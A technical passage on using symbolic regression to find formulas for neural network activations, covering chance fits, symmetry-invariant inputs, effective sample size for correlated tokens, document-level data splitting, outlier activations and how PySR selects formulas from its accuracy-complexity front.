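
| What the search may choose | Chance R² with 2,000 independent tokens |
|---|---|
| A formula, for one fixed channel | 0.016 |
| A formula and one of the 768 channels | 0.022 |
| A direction, for one fixed formula | 0.38 |
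| A formula and a direction | 0.46 |

Picking one of 768 channels hardly matters because it only multiplies the number of candidates by 768, but picking a direction means fitting 768 numbers. By the earlier estimate for counting candidates, a search on a fixed channel would have to try about 10²¹⁰ formulas to reach an R² of 0.38 by chance.

More data lowers these figures only slowly, and getting the figure for one formula down to 0.01 takes about 77,000 independent tokens. With 769 or fewer tokens, least squares can match any formula perfectly. The 2,000 tokens in the running example come from only 40 documents, so they are not fully independent and would probably do worse than the table shows.

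Testing on held-out documents quickly reveals a spurious fit, as long as the researcher fixes both the formula and the direction beforehand. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, a direction fitted to an unrelated formula on 2,000 tokens has an R² of about −0.6 on new tokens, which is much worse than always predicting the average.

A researcher can also choose directions without looking at any formula. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which the activations vary most. Tan and colleagues used it to reduce the output of each feed-forward block in a language network to eight components, then searched for one formula per component. Each component adds only one target to the count of candidates, which protects against chance fits. But later layers may use different directions, so this method doesn't establish which coordinates are right.

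### The Lorenz experiment

When the distilled equations differ from the expected ones, it is easy to blame the coordinates. The Lorenz experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which the network received the three variables mixed into ten channels, makes it possible to check how much of the difference the coordinates can explain. The Lorenz equations, with the constants they used, are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

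dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

The training data were the first half of one long simulated trajectory. The network's first layer compresses the ten channels into three numbers, u₀, u₁ and u₂. A small network in the middle predicts how fast these three change, and a last layer converts the prediction back to ten channels. Training never uses the original x, y and z, so any invertible linear mixture of them would work equally well as u₀, u₁ and u₂.

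PySR then searched for equations for the middle part, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The second one was

du₁/dt = u₀(−0.34u₁ − 4.46) − (u₁ + 0.53)(0.01u₂² − 16.31) + 8.72u₂

This looks nothing like the Lorenz system. Tan and colleagues say this is because the learned coordinates are arbitrary and the network did not capture the dynamics exactly. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together. This stays true if x, y and z are replaced with weighted sums of u₀, u₁ and u₂, plus constants, because multiplying two such sums never gives a product of more than two variables. But multiplying out the equation above gives a term in u₁ × u₂², a product of three. The third equation has similar terms. No linear change of coordinates can produce them, so they must come from errors in the network or in the search.

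This is hard to see from the fit. On the second half of the trajectory, the equations had a mean squared error of 15.65 against a variance of about 8,631, an R² of 0.998. The network's error there was lower, at 8.18, but the equations predicted better than the network over 200 new trajectories with random starting points. The equations are a good approximation, and running them reproduces the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system. The cubic terms may be small corrections that happen to help in the region the training trajectory visits.

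Because this is a simulation, a researcher could fit the 12 numbers (nine weights and three offsets) that convert u₀, u₁ and u₂ back to x, y and z, then rewrite the distilled equations in the original variables and compare them with the Lorenz equations term by term. Nobody has the original variables for a language network, so researchers can compare only properties that a change of coordinates doesn't alter, such as the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term.

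## Replacing units with symmetry and invariance constraints

Quantities that don't change with the coordinate system are useful both before and after a search. If the search can use only these quantities as inputs, it can't return a formula that depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. This restriction rules out formulas before any fitting begins, as unit constraints do.

### Inputs that a symmetry leaves unchanged

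An attention head is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. It computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, often with 64 numbers each. The attention score between the two tokens is proportional to the inner product q·k, the sum of the products of matching entries.

If a quantity depends only on q and k, and stays the same when we rotate both vectors together, then it is a function of three numbers, the lengths |q| and |k| and the inner product q·k. This is because we can rotate the vectors until q lies along the first axis and k lies in the plane of the first two. At most three of the 128 numbers in q and k are then nonzero, and |q|, |k| and q·k determine all three, apart from a sign that a further rotation can flip.

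The dot product q·k takes 255 nodes when written out in coordinates (128 inputs, 64 multiplications and 63 additions), which exceeds the nine-node limit of the running example. Supplying q·k as an input reduces this to one node. Using three inputs instead of 128 also cuts the number of candidate trees from about 1.1 × 10¹³ to 7.4 million. On 2,000 independent rows, this only lowers the chance R² from 0.030 to 0.016, so the main benefit is that the search can reach the right formula. The constraint excludes any formula that singles out a coordinate, such as q₁ + k₅.

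The right inputs for a formula depend on the network's symmetries. If an attention head multiplies its queries and keys without transforming them first, we can double every query and halve every key without changing any score. More generally, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose. This can change the lengths of the queries and keys, but not q·k. Adding the same number to all the logits, the scores a language network gives to each possible next token, leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a formula should use differences between logits.

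Inner products between the residual stream and the weights that read it are also legitimate inputs, because rotating both together leaves them unchanged, as with 3a + b in the earlier example. A search limited to lengths would miss them.

Some layers break the rotation symmetry. After a ReLU, the only remaining symmetries are reordering and positive rescaling of the units. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the channels and divides by their standard deviation, which turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If we rotate (3, 1) by 45 degrees, apply LayerNorm and rotate back, we get (0, 1.41) instead. RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square, preserves rotation symmetry once we move its per-channel weights into the next layer. With LayerNorm, the researcher should add the channel mean to the list of inputs.

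Work on differential equations provides some evidence that invariant inputs help. In *Discovering Symbolic Differential Equations with Symmetry Invariants*, Yang, Bhat and colleagues (2025) rely on a theorem that an equation has a given symmetry exactly when it can be written using only quantities the symmetry leaves unchanged. They ran PySR 100 times on each of three systems, with either the raw variables or the invariants as inputs.

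| System | Inputs, raw → invariant | Correct equation, raw → invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in shallow water | 17 → 14 | 90% → 100% |
| Flow through a porous material | 8 → 7 | 0% → 79% |
| Two reacting, diffusing chemicals | 17 → 16 | 0% → 81% |

The number of inputs barely fell, so most of the gain probably came from better building blocks, such as u² + v² for the two chemicals. But Yang and colleagues also rewrote the invariants in simple, physically familiar forms, which is harder for someone who doesn't know what the answer looks like. Their method runs a separate search with each invariant as the target and keeps the best result, so the count of candidates should include those extra searches.

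All this assumes that the researcher knows the symmetry. *Governing Equation Discovery from Data Based on Differential Invariants* (2025) makes the same assumption, and suggests discovering the symmetry from data first if it isn't known. *Discovering Symmetries of ODEs by Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses a formula search to find symmetries that standard computer algebra struggles with, but it needs the system's equations, which someone studying a network doesn't have. A researcher can work out the symmetries of a network's architecture from how the layers connect, but has to test for symmetries in the function it has learned.

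### Fixing the coordinates before the search

A researcher can also keep the raw coordinates but convert them to a standard form first. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, do this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a vector h, the hidden state, after each item. Their system, MIPS, turns a trained network into a short Python program. In the simplest case the update is

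hᵢ = W hᵢ₋₁ + V xᵢ + b

where xᵢ is the current item. For any invertible matrix A, the network can store Ah instead of h. Its outputs stay the same if W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and the output layer undoes A. MIPS simplifies the network in five steps, always in this order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. This only makes the next step numerically stable.
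2. The Jordan normal form makes W as close to diagonal as possible, so that each hidden number evolves alone or receives input from just one neighbour.
3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the freedom that remains once W is fixed to simplify V, which controls how new items enter.
4. De-biasing removes any part of b that W would erase at the next step, and adjusts the output layer to compensate.
5. Quantization rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

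One network had learned to add up the last five items. Without these steps, the extracted program had updates such as a = −b + c + 190 and returned −d + 483. With them, the program stored the last five items in five variables and returned their sum.

The Jordan form is sensitive to small changes in a matrix. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) can be diagonalized for every δ except zero, but the change of coordinates that does so becomes singular as δ approaches zero. Trained weights are never exactly zero, so MIPS treats δ as zero when it is below 0.7. This cutoff is generous, but a poor choice of coordinates leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and can only make the formulas longer. Rounding does change the network, so the outputs need to be checked again afterwards.

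MIPS then looks for whole numbers in the hidden states. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. In several dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the volumes of cells spanned by the points. A formula then has to reproduce the resulting table of whole numbers exactly. This is a much stricter test than a high R² because it excludes every approximate formula.

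But a fine enough grid will fit any set of points, so Michaud and colleagues try many tolerances and keep the grid that gives the shortest total description of the whole numbers and the leftover errors. Very fine grids are penalized because their whole numbers are large and take longer to describe. If the states form clusters that represent bits, MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one with the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 labellings and three allow 40,320, which also adds to the number of candidates.

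The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It tends to fail when noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries in the table, or when the network stores a continuous quantity, as in tasks that require finding the most frequent item. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

### Testing a component for symmetry and separability

AI Feynman tests for symmetries, so the user doesn't have to specify them in advance. To test whether a function depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, it adds the same number to both and checks whether the output stays the same. Similar tests detect dependence on a sum, a product or a ratio. For a ratio, it multiplies both inputs by the same number.

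Udrescu and Tegmark rarely had two data points with the same difference x₁ − x₂, so they trained a neural network to interpolate between data points and tested the symmetry on that network. They accepted a symmetry if the violation was less than seven times the network's error on validation data. Someone studying a trained network can skip this extra network and feed the shifted inputs directly into the component, but only if x₁ and x₂ are numbers that the component receives. Discrete inputs, such as the brackets in a piece of code, can't be shifted by a fraction.

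This can greatly reduce the number of candidate formulas. In the running example, sin(x₁ − x₂) × x₃ takes eight nodes, five of them for the difference. If the difference replaces x₁ and x₂ as an input, the formula takes four nodes, and the number of trees up to the required size drops from about a million to 300. There are 12 possible tests (three pairs of inputs and four operations), so a cautious count is 12 × 300 = 3,600.

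Separability means that a function splits into parts with no inputs in common. If f(x₁, x₂) is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂, then for any constants c₁ and c₂

f(x₁, x₂) × f(c₁, c₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂)

Udrescu and Tegmark set c₁ and c₂ to the average inputs and accept the split if the violation is below ten times the validation error. They can then search for the two parts separately, which excludes every formula that mixes x₁ and x₂ in any other way.

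*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extends the tests to cases where x₁ and x₂ enter only through some unknown function h(x₁, x₂). It examines the gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ as x₃ varies. If h exists, changing x₃ can rescale or reverse this gradient but can't otherwise change its direction. The new program solved all twelve new equations with this kind of structure, which were chosen before any testing, while the old one solved five.

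They measure the violation by V, which is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue of the average of v vᵀ, where v is the gradient scaled to length 1. For two inputs, V ranges from 0, when all the gradients lie along one line, to 0.5. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ × x₃ + x₂ has the gradient (x₃, 1) in x₁ and x₂. If the sample contains x₃ = −1 and x₃ = 1, the two gradients are perpendicular and V is 0.5. If it contains 0.9 and 1.1 instead, V is only 0.0025. A narrow sample can therefore make a function look symmetric when it isn't, just as sampling only near 0 can make sin(x) look like x.

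Udrescu and colleagues argue that overfitting is not a common failure for their program, partly because fitted noise tends to hide this kind of structure, so the program finds no formula rather than a spurious one. That seems right for random noise, but it doesn't protect against spurious formulas that come from data covering only a narrow range. One of their other tests needs smooth activation functions because it uses higher derivatives, which are all zero on the linear pieces of a ReLU network.

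### Searching up to an invertible function

Patel and Wetzel match the direction of a neuron's gradient instead of its value, extending an earlier method for classifiers. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, treats two functions f and g as equivalent if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible φ of one variable, because each then determines the other. This equivalence class is hard to search directly, since φ is unknown. So Wetzel uses the chain rule:

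∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) × ∇g(x)

The factor φ′ is a single number at each point, so scaling both gradients to length 1 removes everything but its sign. The search then minimises the average squared distance between the neuron's scaled gradients and the formula's.

Suppose a neuron computes exp(x₁² + 2x₂²). At the point (1, 1), its gradient is e³ × (2, 4), which becomes (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. The formula x₁² + 2x₂² has the same scaled gradient, so its error is zero and the search doesn't have to find the exponential. The formula x₁² + x₂² has a scaled gradient of (0.71, 0.71), so its error, the squared distance from the neuron's scaled gradient, is 0.10.

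Comparing gradient directions excludes formulas with the wrong contours, but it accepts any formula with the right ones, so it loses the scale and offset. The researcher can recover them by fitting the neuron's value f as a function φ of the formula's value g. Plotting f against g can also show that no such function exists. For example, let g(x) = x², and let f(x) be x² for positive x and 2x² for negative x. Their gradients always have the same direction, but g is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, while f is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, so the plot would show two curves. Matching gradient directions guarantee a single φ only where the points with equal g form one connected piece. Patel and Wetzel draw such plots but say the method doesn't require them.

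Wetzel tested the method on networks trained to sort points into two classes, with the final sigmoid removed because it flattens the gradients. In one test, the correct class depended on whether x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² exceeded 5. The search returned 0.712x₁ + x₂ (the paper prints a minus sign, but the square it reports needs a plus). This formula has straight contours instead of the true function's curved ones, so it is a good approximation only where both inputs are positive. There, the ratio of the true function's slopes in x₁ and x₂ stays between 0.67 and 0.75, close to the formula's 0.712.

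Another test used the rule x₁x₂/D > 1, where D is the sum of two squared differences between the other inputs. The search returned x₁x₂ − D, and Wetzel attributes the missing division to an approximation. A simpler explanation is that x₁x₂/D > 1 and x₁x₂ − D > 0 are the same condition whenever D is positive. The class labels determine only the boundary, so training did not require the network to learn the ratio, and x₁x₂ − D may correctly describe what the network learned.

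The most useful test for interpretability showed that a formula can classify the data correctly and still omit half of what the network uses. The data had two features, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, that were always both above 1 or both below 1. A formula search on the labels returned only x₁x₂. Gradient matching on the network returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which followed the network's output much more closely.

ReLU is also a problem here, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Wetzel recommends ELU, a smoother alternative, but a researcher studying an existing network can't change its activation function.

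### Measuring a violation before imposing the symmetry

A learned symmetry is rarely exact. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − 0.9x₂, where the two inputs are independent with variance 1, and a researcher suspects that its activation depends only on x₁ − x₂. Adding a to both inputs changes the activation by 0.1a. If a also has variance 1, the average squared change is 0.01, compared with the activation's variance of 1.81.

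That number limits how well any symmetric formula can fit. Such a formula gives the same value before and after the shift, so its best possible value is halfway between the two activations. Its mean squared error over the original and shifted inputs together is therefore at least a quarter of the average squared change, which here lowers R² by about 0.001. The best symmetric formula on the original inputs is 0.95(x₁ − x₂), with an R² of 0.997.

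The researcher also needs a comparison, because a neuron that ignores both inputs would pass the test perfectly. Adding a to x₁ alone gives an average squared change of 1, a hundred times larger than adding it to both inputs, so this neuron comes close to depending only on the difference. The shifts also need to be as large as the range the formula is meant to cover, since the neuron gives 10 and the symmetric formula gives 0 when both inputs are 100.

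Imposing a symmetry that the system doesn't fully obey can exclude the true formula. When Yang and colleagues made their two chemicals diffuse at different rates, or added an outside force, enforcing strict symmetry reduced the chance of finding the right equation. They then split the coefficients into a part that respects the symmetry and a part that breaks it, and penalized the second part more heavily. This worked better than either strict symmetry or no symmetry. A researcher using PySR could do something similar by adding x₁ − x₂ as an input with a complexity of one, while keeping x₁ and x₂ available with a complexity of two or three.

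## Sampling activations and estimating the effective sample size

The R² that a search can reach by chance depends mainly on the number of independent rows, and recorded activations are rarely independent. Tokens in one document share a subject and an author, and they also share computation because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prompts from one template, such as "The capital of ___ is", differ by a word or two, so the network processes almost the same text each time. In a simulated trajectory, each step starts where the last one ended, so neighbouring states are nearly equal.

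In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each token's activation vector as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variance. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 unrelated directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture about 25% of any vector, but the rest reflects real similarity between the activations.

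The resemblance also depends on the layer. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar activations are at two positions in the same text, using five language models. The similarity decreases with distance but levels off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. In deeper layers it decreases more slowly and levels off at a higher value, so an effective sample size estimated in layer 2 may be far too high for layer 20. These results are averages over whole activation vectors, and a single neuron can behave differently, so the researcher should measure the similarity for the neuron under study.

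### The design effect

Suppose each document contributes m tokens, each activation has variance 1, and any two activations from the same document have correlation ρ. The sum of a document's m activations has variance m + m(m − 1)ρ, compared with m for independent tokens. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect. Education researchers use the same formula when they assign whole seminar groups to a teaching method. If the groups differ in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size for m, or the largest to be cautious.

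Comparing the variation between documents with the variation within them gives an estimate of ρ. Suppose we sample 50 tokens from each of 40 documents, and the activations have a variance of 0.7 within documents, while the 40 document averages have a variance of 0.314. Variation within documents contributes 0.7/50 = 0.014 to the variance of the averages, so differences between documents account for the remaining 0.3. ρ is the between-document share of the total variance, which is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3.

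With 50 tokens per document, the design effect is 15.7, so the 2,000 tokens are equivalent to about 127 independent ones. For 7.4 million candidates, this raises the best R² expected by chance from 0.016 to about 0.22. In the extreme case considered earlier, where ρ is 1, the tokens would be equivalent to only 40 independent ones, and the best R² expected by chance would be 0.55.

In a fit, both the activation and the formula's value can vary slowly. Cameron and Miller (2025) point out in *Spatially Correlated Data* that the relevant correlation for a regression slope is the within-group correlation of the product of the input and the error. If the formula and the activation are unrelated, this correlation is the product of their ρ values. The activation's ρ is 0.3. A formula that takes one value throughout each document has a ρ of 1, so the product is 0.3 and the effective sample size is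 127. A formula with a ρ of 0.3 has a product of 0.09, which gives an effective sample size of 370. Because the search may pick a formula that is constant within each document, 127 is the safer figure.

It is probably a little too safe. A formula that is constant within documents can only explain differences between document averages, which make up about 31% of the variance here. It can explain about 55% of that 31% by chance, which gives an overall R² of 0.17 instead of 0.22.

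### Series that fade and series that drift

The design effect treats all tokens in a document as equally similar, although neighbours usually resemble each other most. For two unrelated series x and a, the corresponding formula is

effective sample size = n / Σ rₓ(k) × rₐ(k), where k runs over all positive and negative lags and zero

Here rₓ(k) is the correlation of x with itself k steps later. If the two autocorrelations shrink by constant factors α and β at each step, this becomes

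effective sample size = n × (1 − αβ) / (1 + αβ)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces the second formula to Bartlett in 1935 and the general formula to later work, including a 1947 paper by Quenouille. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that when α and β are both 0.9, the variance of the correlation is 9.53 times larger than for independent steps. In that case, 2,000 steps are equivalent to about 210 independent steps. When α and β are both 0.95, the factor is 19.51, and 2,000 steps are equivalent to about 103.

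Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's brain. The two people were scanned separately at rest, so only about 5% of the correlations should have passed the usual test. Without the correction, about 35% passed; with it, 2.6% did.

If either series is independent from step to step, every product except the one at lag zero is zero and the ordinary test works, as *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) states. Dependence can also reduce the variance of an association, as *Nonsense associations in Markov random fields with pairwise dependence* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn, 2024) found in some settings on grids and graphs. So strong autocorrelation in the activation doesn't by itself prove that a fit is suspect.

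Both formulas assume that the series keep the same statistical behaviour throughout. A random walk, which adds an independent random step to its previous value each time, violates this assumption. Udny Yule showed in 1926 that unrelated series of this kind often have high correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Phillips proved in 1986 that longer series don't remove the problem, and Ernst and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the correlation between two long, independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. The average R² is therefore about 0.24, about the same as for five independent observations, and recording more steps doesn't reduce it.

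Independent random walks can appear related even under a measure of nonlinear dependence. Zhu and Xie used distance correlation, whose population value is zero only when two quantities are independent. It averaged 0.50 between random walks of 5,000 steps and exceeded 0.3 for 82% of pairs. It averaged 0.025 between the individual steps of the same walks. A neuron that keeps a running total could behave like a random walk, in which case a researcher can search for a formula for its change at each token instead of its level.

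### Recording more documents

Recording more tokens from the same documents adds very little to the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.3, 40 documents are equivalent to at most 40/0.3 ≈ 133 independent tokens, however long the documents are.

| Documents | Tokens from each | Total tokens | Effective sample size | Chance R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 133 | 0.21 |
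| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 909 | 0.034 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.016 |

Since text is plentiful, taking a few tokens from each of many documents is nearly always better than taking many tokens from a few documents. The exception is a formula that describes how an activation changes along a text, which needs consecutive tokens.

Templates have the same limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured it for language models' test scores. One benchmark asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, and the standard error of the average score was 1.88 times what 2,500 independent questions would give. The design effect is 1.88², or about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio of standard errors was 3.05, so the questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones.

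### Splitting the data by document

If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the tokens, each document in the running example has about 40 tokens in the search data and 10 in the held-out data. A formula can then do well on the held-out tokens by encoding which document they came from.

Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all constant within each document and unrelated to the neuron. By the calculation above, the best formula reaches an R² of about 0.17 on the search tokens by chance. Its R² is still about 0.15 on the held-out tokens, because those tokens come from the same 40 documents and share their averages. On new documents, its R² is about −0.17, which is worse than predicting the average.

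This leak has distorted published results. Several studies had used the activations of GPT2-XL, a language model, to predict brain scans of people reading short passages, and had split the sentences at random. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations with features that recorded only which passage a sentence was in and which sentences were close to it. These features contain no language, yet they predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL. When they kept each passage whole when splitting the data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

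So the split has to keep groups together:

- For ordinary text, put all tokens from a document in the same set, and treat near-copies, such as two files with the same licence notice, as one document.
- For prompts, hold out whole templates. If the same names fill every template, hold out some names too, or the search will already have seen every name in the final test.
- For trajectories, hold out whole runs with different starting points. If there is only one run, cut it into long stretches and discard the steps next to each cut. In brain data, *LITcoder* (2025) found that unbroken stretches reduced the inflated scores of random splits, and that trimming the boundaries reduced them further.

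The researcher needs separate data for the search, for choosing a formula from the accuracy-complexity front, and for the final test. Splitting the 40 documents into 24, 8 and 8 would leave 400 tokens for the final test, equivalent to only about 25 independent ones, which is too few to distinguish a good formula from a mediocre one. It is better to divide all 40 between searching and choosing, and collect new documents for the test. Two hundred new documents with five tokens each would be equivalent to about 450 independent tokens.

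### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the data at hand. The ordinary version draws individual rows, which is wrong for grouped data because it treats the rows as independent. The block bootstrap draws whole groups instead.

For the running example, we draw 40 documents at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keep all 50 tokens of each one drawn. We calculate the R² of the chosen formula on these tokens and repeat the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. For the neuron's average activation, with ρ = 0.3, resampling individual tokens instead of documents would give an interval about four times too narrow (the square root of 15.7).

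Dividing a result's variance under the block bootstrap by its variance under the ordinary bootstrap also gives the design effect, without requiring a value for ρ. This works for statistics such as R², where the right ρ is hard to work out by hand.

For one long trajectory, each block is a stretch of consecutive steps several times longer than the autocorrelation lasts. If the autocorrelation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it takes 29 steps to fall below 0.05, so blocks of 100 steps would be reasonable.

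The interval describes only the chosen formula, not the millions that the search rejected. A researcher can rerun the search on each resample to see whether it finds the same formula, but must split the documents into search and held-out sets before resampling so that copies of one document can't land in both. The intervals tend to be too narrow when there are very few groups, and 40 documents is a small number of groups.

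### When a few activations dominate R²

R² counts squared errors, so a few very large activations can decide the whole score. Suppose the 50 tokens from each document include its first token, and that the neuron's activation is 100 on first tokens. On all other tokens it averages 0 with a variance of 1. First tokens are 2% of the sample, and the total variance is

0.02 × 0.98 × 100² + 0.98 × 1 = 196.98

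A formula that gives 100 on first tokens and 0 elsewhere leaves an average squared error of 0.98, so its R² is 1 − 0.98/196.98 = 0.995. If x₁ is the number of tokens before the current one, 100 × exp(−10 × x₁) gives almost exactly these values with six nodes. It explains none of the neuron's variation on the other 98% of tokens. Correcting for chance fits or testing on new documents won't reveal this, because the high activation on first tokens is a real pattern.

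Transformers do produce such values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In that model, massive activations always appeared in the same two channels of the residual stream, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also appeared on commas and on words such as "and" and "of". If one token in 4,096 has an activation of 2,600 and the rest have a variance of 1, that token accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance.

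*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found outliers in the activations of individual feed-forward neurons, which are the inputs to the last step of the feed-forward block, but only in a few early and late layers.

The massive values barely change from one text to another. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, LLaMA2-7B performed as well as before, but setting four of them to zero destroyed its ability to predict text. The network uses them as constants, so a formula that gives a constant on those tokens is correct there. The researcher still has to find out separately what the channel does on other tokens.

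### Scores that show where a formula fails

The simplest remedy is to report the error separately for first tokens, punctuation and other tokens. In the example above, a formula that also explained half of the variation on ordinary tokens would raise the overall R² only from 0.995 to 0.9975, but would raise the R² on ordinary tokens from 0 to 0.5. Separate scores for each document can also show that a formula works for computer code but fails for news articles. A researcher who is only interested in ordinary tokens can leave first tokens out of the search, as long as the plan says so beforehand.

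R² compares a formula with a baseline that always predicts the average activation. The researcher can use a stronger baseline instead, such as the average for each type of token. This baseline would predict 100 on first tokens and 0 elsewhere, so the formula that only detects first tokens would score 0. Position and length are also useful baselines. An untrained GPT2-XL predicted the brain scans surprisingly well, but Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and sentence position alone did slightly better.

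When activations change slowly, the previous value is a useful baseline for predicting the next. If neighbouring activations have a correlation of 0.9, a linear prediction from the previous activation has an R² of 0.81. A formula that scores lower can still be correct, since it doesn't have access to the previous activation, but an R² of 0.8 is less impressive for such a neuron than it sounds.

Neither measure detects a range-limited approximation, so detecting one requires test inputs from outside the sampled range. The formula "x" matches sin(x) almost perfectly near 0 but has an R² of about −33 on inputs spread evenly between 1 and 3. A researcher can get such test inputs by holding out the documents with the largest values of x₁ from the search, by writing unusual texts, such as code with very deeply nested brackets, or by feeding larger numbers directly into the component.

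Unsampled combinations of values matter as much as unsampled values. If x₁ and x₂ always rise together in the data, a test with x₁ high and x₂ low is out of range even though each value appears in the data. Researchers who feed numbers directly into a component can also test values that no real text would produce, and a formula that fails only on those values may still describe what the network does in practice. Researchers should decide in advance what range the formula should cover, test it up to the edges of that range, and publish the range with the formula.

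## Running the search and reading the accuracy-complexity front

With the inputs chosen and the documents divided, the researcher can run the search and then choose a formula from the accuracy-complexity front.

PySR's populations evolve separately, and each keeps a record of its most accurate formula at every complexity. After each round, the program merges these records into one list and copies some formulas from that list back into the populations. It also penalizes formulas of the currently most common size, so that it keeps improving short formulas as well as long ones. In the running example, the final list has at most nine entries, one for each number of nodes.

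According to PySR's *API Reference*, when a data set has more than 1,000 rows, the program by default compares formulas within a population on small random batches and uses all the rows only for the overall list. With 2,000 rows, each batch has 128 rows. If an unusual kind of token appears once in the data, about 94% of batches will not contain it, so a formula that handles it correctly rarely gains an advantage.

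Suppose the front has three formulas, with 1, 3 and 5 nodes and mean squared errors (PySR's default loss) of 4, 0.04 and 0.0003. Each is on the front because no other formula is both as simple and as accurate. Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that the front gives no way to compare them, because it doesn't specify how much accuracy an extra node must add.

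### PySR's score

PySR's answer is to score each formula by how much the logarithm of the loss falls per added node, compared with the next simpler formula on the front:

score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity)

In the example, the 3-node formula scores ln(4/0.04)/2 = 2.30 and the 5-node formula scores ln(0.04/0.0003)/2 = 2.45, so the rule picks the 5-node formula, even though the 3-node formula already removes 99% of the 1-node formula's error. This happens because the score depends on the ratio of losses, and going from 3 to 5 nodes reduces the loss 133-fold, while going from 1 to 3 nodes reduces it 100-fold.

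With its default setting, PySR would discard the 3-node formula before comparing scores. It discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, which here means any loss above 0.00045. This cut-off can change which formula PySR selects. If the 5-node formula had a loss of 0.0005, its score would drop to 2.19 and the 3-node formula would have the higher score, but the default setting would still select the 5-node formula. Setting `model_selection` to "score" removes the cut-off.

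The choice also depends on which other formulas the search found. If it finds a 4-node formula with a loss of 0.0004, that formula scores 4.61 and is chosen, while the 5-node formula's score falls to 0.29.

Desmond considers the score an improvised substitute for a proper statistical trade-off, and little evidence supports using it. Ramlan and others tested PySR's score and four other rules on 20 real data sets and found none reliable on all of them, according to *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026). When Tan and colleagues studied a language model's arithmetic, the front usually contained the correct formula, but the score picked a different one.

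Choosing the most accurate formula works poorly, at least on noisy data. Soltani and colleagues took seven known functions, added noise to 100 points from each, and generated 100 altered versions of each function that fitted the noisy points better than the original. Ranking by training error put the true formula 62nd on average, rather than last, presumably because its constants were refitted too. Four rules that penalise extra constants or length, including one based on description length, ranked the true formula between 5th and 9th on average.

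### When the loss can keep falling

Noise stops the loss from falling much further once the search has found the right formula. If we add measurement noise with a variance of 0.1 to the target in the three-formula example, the losses become 4.1, 0.14 and 0.1003. The 3-node formula's loss is now below the cut-off of 0.150, and it scores 1.69 against 0.17 for the 5-node formula, so PySR picks it. On noise-free activations, PySR picks the 5-node formula from the same list.

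That may be the right choice, since a real but small term also improves accuracy only slightly. But without noise, a series of approximations can keep improving indefinitely. Suppose a neuron computes sin(x), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the researcher allows only addition, multiplication and constants. The table lists x and the best polynomials with one, two and three odd powers of x.

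| Formula | Nodes | Loss | Score | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.0037 | – | 3 |
| c × x | 3 | 0.00057 | 0.93 | 2.71 |
| Cubic | 9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.45 | −1.26 |
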